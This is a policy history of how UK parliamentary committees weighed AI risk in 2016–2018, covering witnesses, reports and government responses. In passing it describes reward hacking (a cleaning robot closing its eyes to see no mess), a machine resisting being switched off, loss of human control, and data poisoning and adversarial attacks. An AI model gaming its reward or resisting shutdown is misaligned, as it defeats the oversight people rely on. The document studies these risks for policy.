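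The other was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They gave the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. While learning, it might try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, so the paper suited a committee that preferred to talk about near-term engineering. But two of the faults it described, a badly specified objective and a machine that exploits its own reward, were the same ones that people at FHI feared in a more capable system. The committee summarised the paper in one sentence, as an examination of "potential AI safety challenges",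 without naming any of them.

#### What the committee took from Cotton-Barratt

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited Cotton-Barratt in several places, mostly for what he said about existing systems or about who should be consulted.

| What Cotton-Barratt told the committee | Where it appears in the report |
|---|---|
| People did not really know how AlphaGo played better than the best human | Paragraph 43, as an example of opaque decisions |
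| Researchers should develop meaningful transparency | Paragraph 45 |
| AI could improve healthcare but would make privacy harder to protect | Paragraph 51 |
| Britain led the world in studying such questions | Paragraph 65 |
| A broad "community of interest" should work on governance | Paragraph 66 |
| The average expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050 | Nowhere |
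| Alignment might be hard, and the government should not assume it would be easy | Nowhere |
| Legislators should ask whether new rules would still be sound for far more capable systems | Nowhere |
| Too few people were working on how to verify advanced systems | Nowhere |

Cotton-Barratt had argued that something which might transform society deserved attention even if it was decades off. Paragraph 59 of the report, which cites him in a footnote, says that some of the more transformational effects of AI "might still be decades away", but that others, such as driverless cars, had already arrived. It concludes that ethical and legal questions therefore deserved attention now. He would have agreed with that conclusion, but the committee's reason for it naturally directs attention to driverless cars rather than to the more distant effects.

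The committee more likely left out forecasts of general AI because the subject was outside the inquiry's terms of reference than because it was cautious about predictions. Jobs were within those terms, and the committee printed the estimate that 35% of jobs were at high risk within two decades, set out the objections to it, and left readers to judge. It could have done the same with the expert surveys and Nick Jennings's much more distant forecast.

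Parts of Cotton-Barratt's evidence were also easy to omit because he had told the members not to try to settle the long-term questions. But he had suggested that the government support academic research on alignment, which a minister could easily have done. The committee could have recommended this in its chapter on research funding, which covers doctoral training centres, robot sales and a national institute for robotics, but not safety research.

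### The DeepMind visit and the vote on the text

On 6 June 2016, between the two hearings, committee members Nicola Blackwood (then still the chair), Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman visited Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. They met two of the company's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, and watched a video of a program that had taught itself to play old Atari games better than people. According to the committee's note, they discussed AlphaGo, the company's health projects, ethics and safety. They were probably surprised to learn that DeepMind's app for detecting acute kidney injury, which had prompted much of the newspaper coverage about patient data, did not use AI.

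The note's single sentence on safety records that it was "incredibly important" and that developers must take responsible measures, such as enabling "safe exploration", to keep AI within defined constraints. Safe exploration means letting a system learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. For more information, the committee referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out two weeks after the visit. Hassabis was better placed than almost anyone to say how far off general AI was and what might go wrong, but the note doesn't record whether he was asked.

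Blackwood left the chair on 19 July, and Tania Mathias took over as interim chair. The committee met on 13 September to agree the report. Five of its ten members attended: Mathias, Borwick, Warman and Chris Green, all Conservatives, and Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party. They agreed all 99 paragraphs, with no recorded amendment or division.

No Labour member attended the meeting where the committee settled what to say about control. Graham Stringer and Jim Dowd, who had pressed witnesses hardest on whether people could control a learning machine, were therefore absent. This may not have mattered much, because members usually see a draft beforehand and can send in comments. The five who came had also all attended the May hearing, including Green, who had raised "value alignment" by name. None of them proposed an amendment on the subject.

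Mathias made similar points in the press release, which WiredGov reposted as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). She said that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*, but that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact". She thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules, but said that scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects had to begin at once.

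### The proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Of the committee's recommendations, this one owed most to the risk researchers. The committee introduced the idea by citing first the Warnock-style commission that FHI, CSER and their partners had proposed, and then Geoff Mulgan's "Machine Intelligence Commission".

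The Commons committee recommended a commission that, unlike Mary Warnock's committee, would be permanent, as Price had wanted. Mulgan, in a paper published by Nesta, had called for institutions that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of technology, but the commission would have had no power to inspect anything. It would examine the implications of "recent and potential developments in AI", establish principles for developing and using the technology, and advise the government "of any regulation required on limits to its progression".

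The last phrase went further than anything else in the report. "Its progression" must mean the progress of AI, so the commission could have advised ministers to limit how capable AI systems became, or to stop some line of research. Cotton-Barratt had not asked for that at the hearing. The phrase and the words "potential developments" together gave the commission enough authority to consider superintelligence.

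But the commission would not have had to do so. The committee never explained the phrase, and nothing earlier in the report discusses limits on progress in AI, except for passages warning that premature regulation could stifle innovation. The remit covered only regulation that was "required", and two paragraphs earlier the members had said that it was too soon to regulate the sector. The report's summary, which more people would have read, lists the commission's tasks as identifying principles, advising the government and fostering public dialogue, and omits the limits. It seems more likely that a drafter chose a broad phrase than that five MPs decided to consider a cap on AI.

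The commission's proposed host institute and membership also suggested a near-term focus. The committee wanted it to work closely with a Council of Data Ethics, which the government had already agreed to set up at the same institute to deal with privacy and the use of data. Members would come from law, social science, philosophy, computing, mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering, and from industry, charities and the public. A philosopher from FHI could have been a member, but the commission did not have the explicitly long-term remit that Price had requested.

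### The replies

The Turing Institute's chief executive, Sir Alan Wilson, wrote to the committee on 21 October 2016 that if the recommendation went ahead, "we would very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission", according to Tech Monitor. Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's third chair that year, replied that he was pleased the institute was "ready to lead" it. Only the committee had asked for the commission, and the government had not agreed to anything, but Tech Monitor reported the exchange as a big step towards an AI ethics board.

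The Royal Society (2016) did not endorse a commission. On the day of the report, it pointed out that it was already reviewing the governance of data and machine learning with the British Academy, and hoped that the results would help the government. Ministers who wanted to avoid creating a new body could now respectably wait for the academies instead.

The prime minister also received scientific advice from the Council for Science and Technology, chaired jointly by Dame Nancy Rothwell and Sir Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Price had wanted to place a long-term AI body under the Chief Scientific Adviser. On 21 October, the same day as the Turing letter, Walport and Rothwell (2016), in *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence (RAAI)*, recommended that the government choose national challenges for the field to work on, expand facilities where companies could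 test robots, and train more specialists. They did not mention long-term risk, and the "serious consequences" they warned of were those of Britain adopting the technology too slowly.

Walport and Rothwell also noted that there was little solid evidence about the social and economic effects of AI and robotics. They advised the prime minister that, because the field was moving so fast, the government would need a clear policy before it was likely to have definitive evidence. Walport, the government's most senior scientist, thus accepted for productivity and jobs much the same argument that Price and Cotton-Barratt had made about advanced AI, that people should prepare before they could be sure.

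Theresa May replied to them on 30 November, in a letter published by 10 Downing Street (2016). In a single sentence about the Commons report, she wrote that it made the case for more coordination through a government strategy and stressed the importance of science and engineering skills, but she did not mention the commission there. Six weeks before the formal response, the prime minister seems to have thought the report was mainly about industrial policy.

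The government published its formal response on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. This was just over three months after the report, although guidance told departments to aim for two. On governance, ministers indicated that they would consult outside experts. The British Academy (2017) reported that Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who led the academies' review, welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and the soundest regulation for AI. They did not welcome a commission, as they surely would have if ministers had agreed to one. They hoped that their own recommendations would shape "the best data governance framework".

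The government had told the committee much the same before the report, when it said it would keep working with the academies, the Government Office for Science and the Turing Institute on ethical questions. The inquiry had therefore changed little on this point. The reply also meant that the principles for AI would come out of a review about data. A data review covers who holds personal information, what they may do with it and whether people have consented. Those questions matter, but a machine could satisfy every rule about personal data and still have the wrong goals.

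Of the report's other requests, the Digital Strategy was the easiest to meet because ministers had already promised it. They published it in March 2017. On robotics, the government had told the committee during the inquiry that it would rely on its forthcoming industrial strategy and better coordination between departments instead of the leadership council that Clark had promised.

Nobody set up the Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The inquiry formally closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election, so the members who had proposed the commission had little time to pursue it. In a May 2018 report published by UK Parliament, their successors recalled this recommendation and an earlier one for a data ethics council. Ministers had accepted the proposal for a council in 2016, but it too had stalled. In their 2017 manifesto, the Conservatives promised a data ethics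 commission instead. When Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked about plans for it that July, the minister, Lord Ashton, answered that the government was committed to "creating a sound ethical framework" for data (Hansard (2017)). That promise eventually led to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but the idea of advising on limits to the progress of AI had disappeared.

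## How the Lords committee weighed superintelligence and extinction, 2017–2018

The House of Lords appointed its AI committee on 29 June 2017, eight weeks after the Commons inquiry closed. The Lords committee received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions, compared with 67 submissions and 12 witnesses in two sessions for the Commons committee. Nick Bostrom, whose book had made superintelligence a subject of public debate, sat on the first panel of witnesses. In their April 2018 report, the members discussed superintelligence in only one sentence of the summary and a few scattered paragraphs, and concluded that the real risks lay elsewhere.

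### The members and their questions

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee of thirteen. Its other members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam, the broadcaster Joan Bakewell, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. None of them was an AI researcher. They appointed Mateja Jamnik, a Cambridge computer scientist, as their specialist adviser, and the company ASI Data Science taught them to program a neural network, the type of software behind most of the recent progress in AI.

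Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, sat in the Lords but not on the committee. The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, urged committee members in its blog post *Artificial Intelligence* to talk to him and to keep an open mind about the long term. It pointed out that eminent peers had been wrong before, citing Lord Kelvin, who declared heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew.

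At the launch, the committee promised to examine questions "relevant to both the present and the future", according to UK Parliament (2017). None of the 11 questions in its call for evidence mentioned general AI or extinction, though several were broad enough to cover them. The first was how AI was likely to develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. The eighth was about ethical implications, and gave safety as one example, after privacy and consent. The members also set themselves five broad questions for the whole inquiry, one of which was what the possible risks of AI were and how to avoid them.

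The call for evidence from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence allowed submissions on long-term risk but did little to encourage them. Its question covered the next 20 years, to 2037, while the surveys that Owen Cotton-Barratt had cited to MPs gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date in the 2040s. A witness who kept strictly to the question could therefore have stopped just before the period that most concerned them. The committee also asked for "pragmatic solutions" and, where possible, practical examples, which are hard to give for a technology that does not yet exist.

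### Bostrom, Hall and Wooldridge

The first hearing was on 10 October 2017, and twelve of the thirteen members attended. The first hour covered the "big picture" issues (UK Parliament, *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI*). Bostrom appeared with the computer scientists Wendy Hall of Southampton, who was about to publish a review of the AI industry for the government, and Michael Wooldridge, who ran the computer science department at Oxford.

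Clement-Jones first asked about AI's biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, Bostrom kept to that decade in his answer. He expected AI to shed light on how the brain works, to improve search engines and advertising, and perhaps to put enough self-driving cars on the road to affect society. He also mentioned autonomous weapons and surveillance, including the facial recognition software that China was introducing to monitor the public. When Clement-Jones asked what was holding AI back, Bostrom said that it was good at recognising patterns but had very little common sense or real understanding of language. He called it "an open question" how far researchers would get with those problems in ten years.

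Hall said most of his examples were "pretty negative". She thought "the genie is out of the bottle" and wanted people to address biased data, accountability for algorithms and the effect on jobs, because things were moving so fast. But she did not think anyone had built something that could mimic the human brain, and she suspected that the habit of talking about "an AI" came from Hollywood.

Wooldridge described AI as software that lets computers do things they could not do before, and so makes new products possible. He was most excited about health, where a phone and a smartwatch might one day detect signs of dementia or heart disease before the patient noticed anything. His main worry about existing systems was that they were opaque, and like the Commons committee, he used AlphaGo as his example.

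In these opening answers, Bostrom and the two computer scientists hardly disagreed. All three described powerful but limited systems that were spreading quickly. Bostrom differs from most sceptics in his view of what might happen once researchers overcome those limits, and a question about the next ten years was unlikely to bring that out. The transcript shows that the witnesses had seen the questions beforehand, so Bostrom would have known the chair would ask about the coming decade. He seems to have decided to answer the question as put.

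### What the institutes and DeepMind told the members

FHI, CSER, the Leverhulme Centre and DeepMind all sent written evidence. Beard (2017) wrote *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* with help from colleagues at CSER. He began with the benefits of AI rather than with the risk of extinction, and argued that the committee should care about who received those benefits as well as how large they were. According to Beard, Stephen Cave, the executive director of the Leverhulme Centre, was the main author of its separate submission.

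Eight members of the committee also visited DeepMind on 13 September 2017, before the hearings began, and met its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The note of the visit, an appendix to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), records that one of the company's objectives was to develop "the world's first general purpose learning machine", which could adapt to any task. DeepMind showed the members a program that had learned to play the arcade game Breakout, and told them that AI was in its infancy and that nobody could fully comprehend what future systems would be able to do. The company was worried about regulation coming too early.

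These statements are hard to reconcile, because nobody can be confident about when it would be too early to regulate a general-purpose machine without foreseeing what it will be able to do. The note does not record whether a member raised this problem or asked what the company would do if it succeeded.

Six members went to Cambridge on 16 November. At Microsoft's research laboratory, the director, Christopher Bishop, told them that AI was overhyped, although he thought software development was going through a transformation. At the Leverhulme Centre, Sarah Dillon, who worked on the stories people tell about AI, said that the real issues were about machines that were incompetent or whose values were not well enough aligned with society's, and "not about malevolent machines".

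Dillon's second point was partly about the alignment problem. But she went on to say that cultural values are often unclear, and that without scrutiny AI might repeat the dominant narratives of the past. This concern is closer to prejudice in existing systems than to the fear that a very capable machine might pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. Because the word "alignment" covered both, a peer could easily have left Cambridge thinking that it was mainly about fairness.

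Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Martina Kunz spoke for CSER at the same meeting. They said AI could help hackers and other "bad actors" carry out targeted cyberattacks on a much larger scale, and warned of an arms race or a new Cold War between countries developing it. They wanted countries to cooperate but were not optimistic about international restrictions. Another group at the Leverhulme Centre told the members that science had no good way of measuring intelligence in its various forms, and no benchmarks for judging the progress of projects like AlphaGo. This made it harder to tell whether general AI was close or far away.

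The notes of these visits are summaries written by the committee's staff, so the speakers may have said more than the notes include. But the risk researchers do seem to have put misuse first when they met the members. They probably had good reasons, since misuse was a serious problem, they were doing original work on it, and politicians already understood crime and war. The drawback was that the members could take their evidence seriously without having to consider whether people might lose control of AI.

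### How the committee used their evidence

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence drew on the institutes most heavily in its discussion of misuse. In paragraph 321 it credited FHI with the point that AI could automate "spear phishing", in which a criminal writes an email tailored to one victim to steal data or install harmful software. It also cited a report on malicious uses of AI, published by FHI, CSER, OpenAI and others in February 2018, in the story that opens the Lords report, about an ordinary day in a world full of AI. The main character gets an email from a partner asking for bank details, decides it is probably fake, and still hesitates before deleting it.

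In paragraph 326, the committee reported that researchers at the Leverhulme Centre had suggested around 1% of AI research was too open to misuse to publish. Two security experts, Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute and Chris Hankin of Imperial College, preferred principles to fixed rules. This evidence led the committee to recommend, in paragraph 329, that funders of AI research make applicants explain how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it.

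In paragraph 397, the committee also credited the Leverhulme Centre with the warning about an arms race. The researchers were concerned that countries competing to build more sophisticated AI might disregard safety and ethics. The members agreed, and wrote in paragraph 399 that Britain should help steer AI in a more cooperative direction. In paragraph 403, they asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common framework for ethical AI.

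The risk researchers' evidence had more practical effect in the Lords than in the Commons. Bostrom and others worried about an arms race, partly because competitors in a hurry might build AI they could not control. The committee could recommend international cooperation without taking a view on that risk.

### The passages on general AI

The committee's main statements about general AI and superintelligence are short and come in different parts of the report.

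| Place in the report | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Summary, page 6 | The committee had discussed superintelligent machines, but thought the real risks were more mundane |
| Paragraph 14 | A definition of general AI as a machine with all of a person's intellectual capacities, which might potentially surpass them |
| Paragraph 16 | A statement that "artificial intelligence" in the report means narrow AI unless the committee says otherwise |
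| Paragraph 23 | A reminder that in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill doubted that general-purpose AI was achievable in the twentieth century, if at all |
| Paragraph 43 | The view of some witnesses that superintelligence was a remote threat and a distraction |
| Appendix 4, page 165 | A historian's comment that many in the field still did not think a general-purpose system feasible |

Paragraph 16, which had the most influence on the rest of the report, gave the committee's two reasons for concentrating on narrow AI. Narrow systems had made great progress and were "likely to have the greatest impact on our lives", while there had been "little to no progress in the development of artificial general intelligence". For the second reason, the committee cited only Wooldridge's written evidence. He was well qualified to judge, with 25 years in the field, but the committee did not compare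 his view with anyone else's. It also did not say what period the first reason covered, although a forecast that was cautious for the next ten years would be bold for the century.

Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London whom the committee had commissioned to study past government policy on AI, wrote the historical appendix. She called Lighthill's assessments "arguably prescient", since nobody had built a general-purpose system by 2000, and added that many people in the field still did not consider it a feasible goal. She gave no source for the last point. It may well have been true, but it is compatible with the surveys that Cotton-Barratt described to the Commons committee, because many researchers could think such a system infeasible while most of their colleagues expected one within a few decades.

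The committee also noted that AI had gone through cycles of excitement and disappointment, and thought "a note of caution would therefore be wise" about the current boom. In a footnote, it qualified this history by citing Luke Muehlhauser of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He had argued that later writers exaggerated how wild the forecasts of the 1960s were, and that many computer scientists had been much more moderate. The committee found this convincing. Muehlhauser had made the study as part of Open Philanthropy's work on the potential risks of advanced AI, so the committee was drawing on the literature on long-term risk, but only as a source of history.

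In paragraph 43, part of a chapter on public attitudes, the committee reported that many AI researchers and other witnesses connected with the industry had complained that films and sensational journalism gave people an unduly negative view of AI. In their opinion, this drew attention to "threats which are still remote", such as superintelligence, and away from more immediate problems. The committee cited John Naughton, a technology columnist, and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher. In the next paragraph, it explained that such witnesses feared the kind of public hostility that genetically modified crops had met in the 1990s.

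The objection that developers have an interest in the public liking their technology is weak against Naughton and Walsh, because Naughton was a persistent critic of the big technology companies and Walsh had campaigned against autonomous weapons. Their argument was about limited attention, and a newspaper or minister busy with killer robots may indeed neglect a biased algorithm. But they assumed that the distant threat deserves less attention than it gets, which is the point in dispute. The committee attributed the opinion to its witnesses and did not expressly adopt it in that chapter.

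The Lords committee came closest to a verdict on superintelligence in the summary of its report, where it wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The members had discussed machines that far surpass human intelligence and a world without work, but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They gave no date or probability for superintelligence, and did not mention any argument from Bostrom or anyone else who took it seriously.

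### What the committee rejected, postponed and left out

The committee rejected superintelligence as a priority but did not rule it out. Its definition of general AI allowed for a machine that surpassed people, and its phrase "little to no progress" referred only to the past. A member could have signed the report while believing that superintelligence would arrive in 2060 and might be dangerous. Opening a Lords debate on the report that November, Clement-Jones praised his colleagues for achieving "such a high degree of unanimity", according to Hansard's *Monday 19th November 2018* (2018). The report's wording on superintelligence was mild enough to make agreement easier.

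In paragraph 386, the committee called blanket rules for AI inappropriate "at this stage" and left existing regulators to deal with their own sectors. It thought the government's planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation might serve as a blueprint for a regulator if one became necessary. But the committee had defined AI as narrow AI, so strictly speaking its decision covered only that. It left open whether general AI would need its own rules and how long before its arrival someone should start writing them.

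The committee also did not ask anyone to work out when it should return to the subject. In Appendix 9 it listed tasks for the new government AI bodies, such as producing guidance on data sharing and attracting more women to AI doctorates, but none of them was to monitor progress towards general AI. The committee had set the subject aside because there had been little progress, so it might have been expected to ask someone to report if that changed.

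In its passages on general AI, the committee did not discuss why a machine might have the wrong goal, whether it might resist being switched off, or how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a near certainty of lesser harms. Its chapter on risks covers three subjects: legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons.

The discussion of liability comes closest to addressing loss of control. In paragraph 317 the members foresaw that an AI system might "malfunction, underperform or otherwise make erroneous decisions", particularly if it learned and evolved "of its own accord". They asked the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, to consider whether existing law would be adequate. This was a sensible response to accidents such as a driverless car hitting someone. Liability can also make companies more careful in advance, but it depends on a victim who can sue and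 a court that can make somebody pay, so it can do little about an accident that leaves neither.

In paragraph 417, the committee also proposed five principles for a voluntary code on AI. The last is that "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" should never be vested in AI. Read literally, this is stronger than anything in the Commons report and would cover a superintelligence as well as a drone. But "vested" refers to power that people choose to hand over, whereas the researchers at Oxford and Cambridge were more worried about power that a machine might acquire without anyone granting it. An organisation could sign the code in good faith and still build such a machine by mistake.

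*UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), UK Parliament's announcement of the report, emphasised that AI could boost the economy and that ethics should be at the centre of its development.

### The all-party groups' meeting on long-term risk

Bostrom argued for concern much more directly at another meeting in Parliament, a joint session of the all-party parliamentary groups on AI and on future generations. All-party groups are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest. They are not select committees, and the government has no duty to reply to what they publish. Rees chaired the meeting, and four speakers discussed how to make AI safe for humans.

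The meeting probably took place in July 2018, three months after the Lords report and too late for the committee to use. The APPG for Future Generations' summary, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, gives the date as 19 July 2017, the day the committee issued its call for evidence, but the year is almost certainly wrong. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who had also sent the committee five pages of evidence, spoke at the meeting and posted her speech in July 2018. In it she thanked Avin for talking about "our malicious actors report", which came out in February 2018. She also disagreed with something Barack Obama had said that week, then argued that a higher minimum wage was better than a basic income. Obama had raised the idea of a universal income in a lecture in Johannesburg on 17 July 2018.

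Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former White House adviser, spoke first. He expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems, with people coordinating them and building new ones. He predicted a long series of small shocks as AI took over one kind of work after another, rather than an "intelligence explosion" in which machines rapidly improve themselves. He feared that people would lose control by building systems so complex and interconnected that nobody understood them or knew how to secure them, though he did not think machines would seize control. He also thought people would use AI to attack and oppress each other. But he believed that people could experiment and learn while the problems were growing slowly.

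Bryson argued against an intelligence explosion on physical grounds. Computation takes time, space and energy, and the number of plans a machine might have to consider grows very quickly as the plans get longer. With 100 possible actions, there are 10,000 two-step plans (100 × 100) and 100 billion billion ten-step plans. She concluded that no machine could search them all, so omniscience was not a real threat and no single algorithm could solve all of AI. This is a good argument against a machine that knows everything, but it is less effective against one that is merely much better than people, because human brains face the same problem and manage with shortcuts, and a machine might find better ones.

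According to the APPG for Future Generations, Bostrom answered that there was "a very real chance" of superior general AI in the next few decades, and that even people who thought it unlikely should not ignore the risk. He pointed to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Programmers once had to break a problem into parts and write rules for each, but the new systems learned from raw data and could therefore handle a much wider range of problems.

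He set out three challenges for policymakers. The first was to keep intelligent systems under human control. He said that if nobody solved this, such systems were virtually certain to harm humanity sooner or later, and that researchers had far fewer resources for the work than they needed. The second was to stop countries and companies from racing each other. The third was to keep people from mistreating any machines that turned out to deserve moral protection. His prediction of harm applied only to a world that had built very powerful systems without learning to control them, and he gave no figure for how likely that world was.

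Avin said there was no single set of AI risks, and considered what a government could regulate. He thought regulating algorithms would work badly because ideas spread, and regulating hardware would work better because some countries have much more of it than others. But governments knew very little about what any particular computer was being used for. They could also regulate data or the training of AI specialists. He complained that when the government thought about AI education at all, it focused on economic growth and gave little attention to risk.

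Bryson had spoken before Bostrom, so she replied to him in her post. He had used AlphaGo as an example of very rapid progress. She wrote that Felten and others had shown that programs had been improving at Go at a steady rate, and that anyone who looked could have predicted to within a few months when they would pass human players. She also argued that people had designed Go to be fun for people, so success at it might not carry over to other problems, and that nobody was going to combine every human ability in one system and give it the motives of an ape.

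The point about Go supports her opponents as much as it supports her. If progress was steady and predictable, and most people were still astonished when a program beat the best players, more general systems could surprise them in the same way. The point about apes is a fair reply to anyone who expects machines to want power for its own sake, but it doesn't address Stuart Russell's example of a robot that avoids being switched off only because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were off.

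Bostrom's remark that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years annoyed Bryson most. "This is false and drives me insane," she wrote. Engineers had worked on software safety for decades, and her own 2001 doctorate was on the systems engineering of human-like AI. She was right about the history, and a minister who wanted safe AI could have learned a lot from people who certify aircraft software. But software safety engineering did not yet have a general method for machines that learn, as Nick Jennings, AAAI and UKCRC, none of them alarmists, had told the Commons committee in 2016.

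## What the Lords report recommended on present harms, and what the government accepted

The Lords committee ended its report with 74 conclusions and recommendations, mostly about AI that people were already using or soon would be. The government replied about ten weeks later, on 27 June 2018. In a covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018), the ministers for science and for digital industries, wrote that they were "reassured" that the committee's recommendations were in line with the government's own work. The recommendations mostly were, since the committee had welcomed much of what ministers announced during its inquiry. When the committee asked for something different, the government tended to postpone the matter or say no.

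### Five principles for an ethical code

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence received dozens of definitions of AI and adopted the government's own, from the industrial strategy of November 2017. It covers technologies that perform tasks which "would otherwise require human intelligence", such as recognising speech or translating a language. The members added only that such systems can now usually learn or adapt. They then proposed five principles as the starting point for a code:

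1. Developers should build AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data.
4. Everyone has a right to an education that helps them thrive alongside AI.
5. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The committee wanted the code to be written by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that ministers were about to set up. Companies and public bodies would sign the code voluntarily. An outside organisation would check on them and, in extreme cases, might withdraw its seal of approval.

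Witnesses had given the committee reasons to doubt that a voluntary code would work. Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia struggled to say how his firm made sure its staff followed its ethical principles, because "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch thought that voluntary measures were hopeless while people disagreed about what was acceptable, and that only law would work. The committee answered that the code could later become the basis of a law.

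The government did not commit to a code. *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) said that the new centre would identify whatever measures were needed and choose its projects after a public consultation that summer.

### Explanations, data and skills

The committee accepted that full technical transparency, which would let an expert see how a system works inside, might be impossible for some kinds of AI. But it wrote that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Companies might therefore have to delay some uses of deep neural networks, since nobody could yet thoroughly explain their decisions. The committee also said that regulators should be able to require a more transparent system where safety was critical, even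 if it was less accurate.

Of all the recommendations, this one came closest to restricting systems that their own makers did not understand. The members were thinking of medical and financial decisions, for example, but the rule would have applied equally to a far more capable system.

Ministers rejected it, replying that too much emphasis on transparency might deter people from using AI. The Department of Health and Social Care objected that the rule could disrupt existing programmes, because many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, would rely on deep learning. It preferred partial explanations, such as showing how much weight an algorithm gave to each piece of information, or what change in the facts would have changed the result. Many patients would probably choose an accurate scan over a well-explained one. But a partial explanation of one decision gives a doctor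 little idea of how the system will behave in an untested case. Witnesses had described this difficulty to MPs in 2016.

The recommendations on personal data were less contentious. The government planned "data trusts", agreements under which organisations could share data to develop AI. The committee pointed out that the people whose data was in a trust would have no say in running it, and ministers promised to consider how to represent them. The committee also wanted industry to agree on a way of telling consumers when AI was making a significant decision about them. Ministers said they would raise this with the new AI Council, and left each business to decide what to disclose in the meantime.

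The committee was worried about the power of a few large, mostly American companies that held enormous amounts of data. It urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review whether these companies were monopolising data. The authority replied that digital markets were already a priority and that it was building a team of data scientists and economists to study them, but did not promise the review.

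The committee asked ministers to reserve part of a new £2.5 billion investment fund for AI companies that wanted to grow, to help small British firms compete. The government refused because the fund was not supposed to favour any sector. The committee also asked for more doctoral places, short conversion courses and more visas for AI specialists. Ministers responded to the visa request by citing their decision to double the number of visas for people of exceptional talent to 2,000 a year. The committee had already welcomed that increase but judged it insufficient.

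### Who pays when a system causes harm

Courts deciding compensation claims often ask what behaviour was reasonable and what harm was foreseeable. Kemp Little, a law firm, told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that AI challenged both ideas "in a fundamental way". Suppose a driverless car, trained on millions of miles of driving, mistakes a shadow for a wall and brakes so hard that the car behind hits it. The injured driver may have to show that somebody was careless, but no engineer wrote a rule about shadows, and the engineers may be unable to say why the car braked.

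The lawyers who gave evidence disagreed about whether this called for new law. Chris Reed thought the courts would cope, because somebody is always using the algorithm and the law can hold that person responsible. He conceded that a case that depended on evidence from designers abroad would be "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Karen Yeung, then at King's College London, agreed that the courts would have to find a solution, but pointed out that by then "somebody will have been harmed already". Among the manufacturers, Dyson's witness could not foresee any of its products falling outside existing law, while Fujitsu's wanted new definitions of liability "very soon".

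In February 2017 the European Parliament had called for compulsory insurance for self-driving cars and asked the European Commission to consider giving robots a legal status of their own. The Lords committee did not go so far, but it wanted the Law Commission to finish its review of existing law "as soon as possible", partly because it expected businesses and the public to avoid AI if they could not tell who would be liable for its mistakes.

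The government welcomed the recommendation but did not adopt it. It replied that the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the AI Council would take the concerns into account and, "as appropriate", engage the Law Commission. The centre and the council did not yet exist, and the government set no date for any of these steps.

### Criminal misuse and cyber security

Witnesses described attacks on AI as well as attacks that use it. Researchers had made image recognition systems misidentify pictures by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. Rotating the picture or zooming in a little often removed the effect, and the committee admitted that it was unclear how serious the problem would be in practice. NCC Group, a cyber security company, warned that attackers might also corrupt the data from which a system learns. The committee was surprised that the Cabinet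 Office's interim cyber security strategy mentioned the opportunities of AI but none of the risks, and asked for the final version to cover both. The government agreed, and the digital department promised to consider the point.

FHI and CSER did better on this subject than on any other. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, their joint report with OpenAI and others, was the work of 26 experts. It came out after the hearings had ended and only weeks before the committee sent its own report to be printed on 13 March 2018, so the members must have added their citation of it late.

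The researchers' evidence on misuse led to a recommendation that funders should question applicants about misuse, and the government replied to it. The committee made no recommendation about their evidence on losing control of advanced AI, so ministers had nothing to answer. The members evidently did not regard the institutes as unreliable, since they trusted them on misuse. But on misuse they could also hear from security companies with no connection to Oxford or Cambridge, and could read a poll from a 2017 hacking conference in which 62% of respondents believed hackers were already using machine learning. They could also address recommendations on misuse to the research councils, which decide which projects to fund, and the Cabinet Office, which was writing a strategy. No official was responsible for controlling advanced AI, because it did not exist.

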